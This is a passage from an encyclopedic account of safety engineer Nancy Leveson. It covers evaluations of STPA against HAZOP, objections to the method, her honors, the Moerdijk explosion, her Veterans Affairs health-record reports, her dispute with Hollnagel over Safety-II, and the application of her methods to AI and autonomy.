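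A blind comparison deals with part of that objection. Faisal Jamal, Kamran Arif, Arooba Arooj and Thomas (2022) compared STPA with the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the standard method in the process industry, in which a team goes through a design with prompts such as "no flow". Separate teams of qualified experts applied the two methods to a real system whose flaws had already caused a costly incident, which neither team knew about. According to MIT PSASS, the STPA team anticipated the causes and recommended changes that would have prevented the incident, while the HAZOP team missed critical ones. This is the best test of the group's claims, because the findings could be checked against an incident that neither team could have tailored its work to. Still, the study covered only one system, with one team for each method, so STPA's better result might be due to the team that used it.

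In one of two trials involving regulators, Thomas and three co-authors taught STPA to staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They reported in 2021 that the staff had found real control-system flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. The staff considered STPA a suitable complement to the agency's existing work, a more modest position than Leveson's call for a new paradigm.

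The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Thomas published the broadest evaluation in 2024. Experts from the FAA, its European and Brazilian counterparts, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA tried STPA on real systems and compared it with current practice and recent accidents, including those of the Boeing 737 MAX. They identified benefits and limitations, and considered where regulators and industry could apply the method.

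Lee or Thomas took part in all of these evaluations, so comparisons by people with no stake in the outcome are still needed. The evaluations also measured hazards found, and finding more hazards does not guarantee fewer accidents. In a 2014 letter, the physician Philip Levitt challenged the systems approach in medicine because rates of harm to patients were not improving. Leveson and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker replied that the "bad apple" theory, which blames individuals, would not work either.

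### Objections and replies

STPA can take a lot of work. Three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations for each command, but ten give 1,024, and a large system has many commands. Leveson (2024), in *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, nevertheless claims that the systems approach makes analysis "orders of magnitude less expensive", which would mean a saving of at least 99%. Finding a flaw before anyone builds the system can certainly save money, but the saving comes partly from starting early, whatever the method. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, seems less satisfied than Leveson, as he still lists less effort and less repetition among his goals for improving the method.

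The results also depend on who does the analysis, particularly in the last step, the search for scenarios. Leveson calls this the usual "magic" step of a hazard analysis, though she says STPA gives more guidance than older methods. An unsafe control action has a fixed form that states who gives the command, whether they give it or fail to, what it is, and in what circumstances. Scenarios had no such form, and Thomas's *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (2023) proposes to make them more rigorous. Analysts would begin with a few broad scenarios, which reviewers can check for gaps, and add detail only where they have not yet found a solution. Users outside MIT have also changed the method. Berger's *STPA Guide*, written in 2023 for the Finnish research center VTT, departs from the official handbook in places and adds optional extensions.

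Another complaint is that STPA produces no probabilities. Leveson's group answers that nobody has data on how likely a requirement is to be wrong, and that engineers who discover a flaw should fix it instead of estimating its likelihood. The 10⁻¹¹ in the Therac-25's fault tree is a good example of the kind of estimate they worry about. But companies cannot fix everything at once and need some way to decide what to fix first. In 2021, Dro Gregorian and Sam Yoo, two master's students at MIT, ranked STPA's findings by how effectively engineers could mitigate them, without estimating their likelihood. This ranking helps companies set priorities, but regulators cannot use it to estimate how often an aircraft will crash.

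That matters for certification, because aviation authorities expect manufacturers to show that catastrophic failures are extremely rare. Members of the group have tried to show that STPA fits existing rules. Leveson wrote a 2020 paper on its compliance with the US military's system safety standard, and Sarah Summers, an Air Force major, argued in her 2018 thesis that it complies with the military's airworthiness handbook. Leveson also thinks that certification puts too much effort into proving a finished design safe, and that the effort should go into designing it safely. The NRC staff thought the agency could use STPA to simplify its guidance on digital control systems, because STPA ties an analysis closely to the regulations.

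## Honors and her position in 2026

Professional societies have honored Leveson since the 1990s, at first for software safety and later also for STAMP, her accident model. Regulators are still working out how far to rely on STPA.

| Year | Honor | Given by | Work recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Information Systems Award | American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics | Developing the field of software safety and promoting responsible engineering where life and property are at stake |
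| 1995 | Fellow | Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | Achievement in computing |
| 1999 | Allen Newell Award | ACM | Outstanding research in computer science |
| 2000 | Election as a member | National Academy of Engineering | Contributions to software safety |
| 2004 or 2005 | Outstanding Research Award | SIGSOFT, the ACM's software engineering group | Research in software engineering |
| 2016 | Vladimir Syromyatnikov Safety-by-Design Award | International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety | An accident model for complex space systems |
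| 2020 | Medal for Environmental and Safety Technologies | Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) | Software safety and system safety modeling |

MIT AeroAstro gives 2005 for the SIGSOFT award, though other sources give 2004.

Leveson was elected to the National Academy of Engineering in 2000, one of 78 new members, "for contributions to software safety". According to MIT News' *Three faculty, 11 alumni elected to NAE* (2000), election is among the highest professional distinctions for an engineer. It honors important contributions to engineering theory and practice, and unusual accomplishment in pioneering new fields of technology. Leveson had only just moved to MIT, so the Academy was honoring her work at Irvine and Seattle. At about the same time, she decided that her field had stopped making progress.

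The later award citations reflect her change of direction. In 2016 the chairman of the space safety association's award committee praised her for an "innovative powerful accident model based on systems theory", according to MIT News' *Nancy Leveson receives space safety award*. IEEE (2020) covered both halves of her career and said international standards for her tools were on the way. At least one has since appeared. MIT's *2025 STAMP Workshop Program / Schedule* (2025) lists a talk on the creation of SAE J3307, which the speaker called the first STPA standard.

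### Her position at MIT

In mid-2026, MIT AeroAstro's *Faculty* list gave Leveson's title as Jerome C. Hunsaker Professor, which three of her colleagues also held. This chair is separate from the Hunsaker visiting professorship that first brought her to MIT for 1997–98. The list marked several senior colleagues as "post tenure", but not her.

John Thomas now does much of the work of running the group's network. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas, 2026) lists him as executive director of PSASS and co-director of MIT's Engineering Systems Lab. Leveson continues to write, often for industries that have been slow to adopt her methods.

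### A textbook and a chemical plant

Her third book, *An Introduction to System Safety Engineering*, came out in 2023. It sorts the causes of accidents into three levels. The lowest is the events themselves, such as an explosion. The middle level is the conditions that directly produced them, such as a badly designed valve or an operator who missed something. The highest is the systemic causes, which explain why those conditions existed, such as managers growing complacent or being under pressure to keep up production. The events are usually specific to one accident, but a single systemic cause can contribute to many, so Leveson expects the most benefit from removing systemic causes.

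Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, applies this to a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the plant and warming the reactors with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The ethylbenzene and catalyst reacted and gave off gas. An automatic device then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, and the pressure rose until a reactor exploded.

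The protective devices had worked as designed. The operators had turned up the heat because the reactor seemed to be starting too slowly, and nothing showed them how fast the temperature was rising. Leveson looks beyond the operators to the plant's managers, who had let inexperienced operators write the restart instructions, and to Shell, which had already had similar incidents with the changed catalyst elsewhere. Government inspectors had mostly checked that the company had the right documents.

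She wrote the paper, published in April 2026, for the process industry, where most companies use the older HAZOP method instead of STPA. Her main evidence is the 2022 comparison of the two methods, and she adds details that make it more impressive but harder to interpret. At a fertilizer plant, the HAZOP team analyzed part of the system and produced 436 actions but missed a requirement to shut off a gas supply valve, an omission that contributed to a hydrogen fire. The STPA team found the problem with less than half the people and time.

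However, the HAZOP team did its analysis before the plant opened, while the STPA team did its analysis after the fire, without knowing about it. The comparison was therefore based on an incident that HAZOP had already missed, so HAZOP could not have done better than STPA. A fairer test would start with plants where nothing had yet gone wrong and also count the hazards that only HAZOP found.

Leveson herself asks for more comparisons, including of cost, a subject on which she is more careful than she was in her 2024 slides. She also accepts that the process industry may choose something other than STAMP, as long as it updates its tools.

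### Health records at the Department of Veterans Affairs

Much of her other recent work is about health care. In 2023 she, Thomas and two colleagues reported to the US Food and Drug Administration on how laboratories, hospitals and agencies exchange test results. They interviewed fifty people and found that several agencies each oversaw part of the exchange, with gaps between them. Three reports followed in 2025 on the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. MIT PSASS summarizes them.

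In the April report, Leveson and Stephen Powell examined the VA's attempt, begun in 2018, to replace its electronic health records system with a commercial one from Oracle Cerner. They put the defect rate at 39% in the new system's clinical data dictionary, which defines the terms the records use. Flaws that made the software hard to use had contributed to patient harm, including deaths. The VA had left clinical experts out of the purchase and had no clear requirements for the system. It paused the rollout in 2023, but many of the problems remained two years later, and the estimated cost had risen from $16 billion to $50 billion.

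Leveson and Powell concluded that the VA should not simply continue as it was. It could fix every known defect before continuing, develop a modern system with industry, or commission one for its own needs. Whichever it chose, they wanted it to put patients' safety ahead of speed.

One of two reports from September, by Thomas, Eugenia Kim, Polly Harrington and Leveson, applies STPA to the VA's health software, including programs that help clinicians make decisions. They found seven systemic weaknesses:

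- feedback that arrived late or that nobody used
- monitoring that began only after trouble
- limited resources
- inadequate oversight
- competing priorities
- clinical rules in the software that nobody was responsible for
- too little learning from past events

In the other September report, *A Safety Management System for Health Information Technology (HIT)*, Leveson, Thomas and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy. They recommend that hospitals analyze hazards in advance, put prevention ahead of reaction, and stop confusing safety with reliability. The engineer from Hughes had made the last point to Leveson in 1981. The reports diagnose problems and propose changes, so evidence that the changes make patients safer would have to come from hospitals that adopt them.

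### Safety-III

Her work on health care has also brought her into a dispute with Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher at the University of Southern Denmark. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) called for a new approach to safety. Hollnagel defines Safety-I as a state where as few things as possible go wrong, and Safety-II as one where as many things as possible go right. He describes Safety-I as reactive and inclined to see people as a hazard, while Safety-II treats them as a resource because they can adapt when conditions change.

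Leveson replied in July 2020 with a paper called *Safety III*, and in January 2026 with a new version for health care, *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026). In the new version, she objects that no industry has ever practiced Safety-I as Hollnagel describes it. Hospitals, for instance, sterilize their equipment without waiting for an outbreak. She also finds the terms "right" and "wrong" too vague to be useful. A chemical plant can meet its production quota and release more pollution on the same day, so getting more things right doesn't necessarily reduce the number that go wrong.

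Her strongest argument is that people can draw the wrong lessons from success. Staff who skip a step a hundred times without harm may conclude that it is unnecessary, when the conditions in which it matters have not yet come up. The Therac-25 had given hundreds of treatments before its first massive overdose.

She agrees with Hollnagel that people's flexibility helps keep systems safe, but argues that designers have to make that flexibility possible. People need to know that something is wrong, get accurate information while there is still time to act, and have a way to act. In 2011, a tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement of the Fukushima nuclear plant. The operators were well trained, but they lost their instruments and much of their control over the reactors.

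In one of her examples, a hospital patient did not receive a necessary drug before surgery. The nurse had never given it in similar cases, and no harm had followed. But this was a new type of operation that required the drug, and nobody had told the nurse. The usual conversation between doctor and nurse did not cover it, the electronic record did not show who was responsible, and everyone thought someone else was giving it. Blaming the nurse would not have fixed any of these problems. The same thing had happened three times before anyone investigated it with Leveson's methods.

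But the example also supports Hollnagel's approach. Someone who had studied how the staff prepared patients when all was going well might have noticed that nobody was responsible for checking the drug. Leveson says that investigators already know why things usually go right, but people at this hospital evidently did not know how the work was done. She also complains that Safety-II offers no technique for anticipating trouble, but Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues, in *Resilience Engineering concepts, Safety-II language, FRAM practice, and co-creating communities*, list one, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, among Hollnagel's contributions to patient safety. They also credit him with a "systems-based alternative" to models of error and compliance, which is close to what Leveson says she offers.

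Her main evidence that a systems approach works is aviation, where airlines have greatly reduced their accident rates. But she says Safety-III is only now becoming the prevailing approach for the most complex systems. Most of the improvement must therefore have come under standard system safety engineering, which still explains accidents as chains of events. The airlines' record is good evidence for looking for hazards in advance, but weaker evidence for STAMP in particular.

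### AI and autonomy

In her April 2026 paper, Leveson wrote that introducing AI into process control "will exacerbate all of these problems", referring to the problems of people who supervise automation. Operators used to run equipment directly, following set procedures. Now they mostly supervise the computers that run it, and the decisions left to them are harder and do not fit a procedure written in advance. She recommended more training for operators and systems designed around the people who use them.

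Three months earlier, in *Safety-III*, she argued that airlines want to take pilots out of cockpits because pilots are expensive and scarce, and that the Federal Aviation Administration is resisting single-pilot cockpits for the sake of safety. She described the safety performance of pilotless drones as "surprisingly poor" and said that the military accepts it because its tradeoffs are different. People remain in automated systems to deal with events that the designers did not foresee. Like a human operator, software that has to respond to a hazard needs some way to detect it.

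In her 2024 slides, Leveson linked new causes of losses especially to software and autonomy, but she is not against autonomy as such. In January 2025, she and five co-authors published a design for vertical takeoff and landing drones that combined computer vision with STPA.

Others have written at more length about applying her methods to AI. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) offered tools for applying each of her main lessons to the design and governance of AI. More such work has appeared at the annual STAMP workshop, which drew people from 97 countries between 2012 and 2024 (Moreira and Lahoz, *Key Insights and Findings from the STAMP Workshops at MIT*). Leveson and Thomas opened the September 2025 workshop, held online, where Matthew Walsh and David Schulker of Carnegie Mellon University described using CAST, her accident analysis method, on nearly 100 AI incidents.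 The losses in those incidents included lives, property and people's freedom.

The next workshop took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on March 23–26, 2026, where Thomas led a practice session with two Google employees. In *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Negri (2026) presented a design, still in development at Amazon, in which a separate supervisor monitors a robot while it runs. He argued that the classical safety standards are based on the assumption that engineers can fully specify a machine's behavior in advance. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute gave a talk on using wargames to analyze the security of AI systems with a version of STPA. In April, the institute followed the talk with a public webcast on STPA for systems that include AI (Software Engineering Institute, 2026).

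Snover (2026), who attended in March, drew a more sweeping conclusion. *AI Safety Is a Category Error* argues that an AI model is only a component, and that only whole systems can be safe or unsafe. This is close to Leveson's view that safety depends on context, but the attack on AI safety research is Snover's own. His example is an app that can answer only "hot dog" or "not hot dog", and no model could do much harm with those two answers. Engineers can set such tight limits only on narrow products. A model that writes and runs its own programs can do far more things than anyone could check in advance, so the safety of the whole system depends partly on how the model tends to behave.
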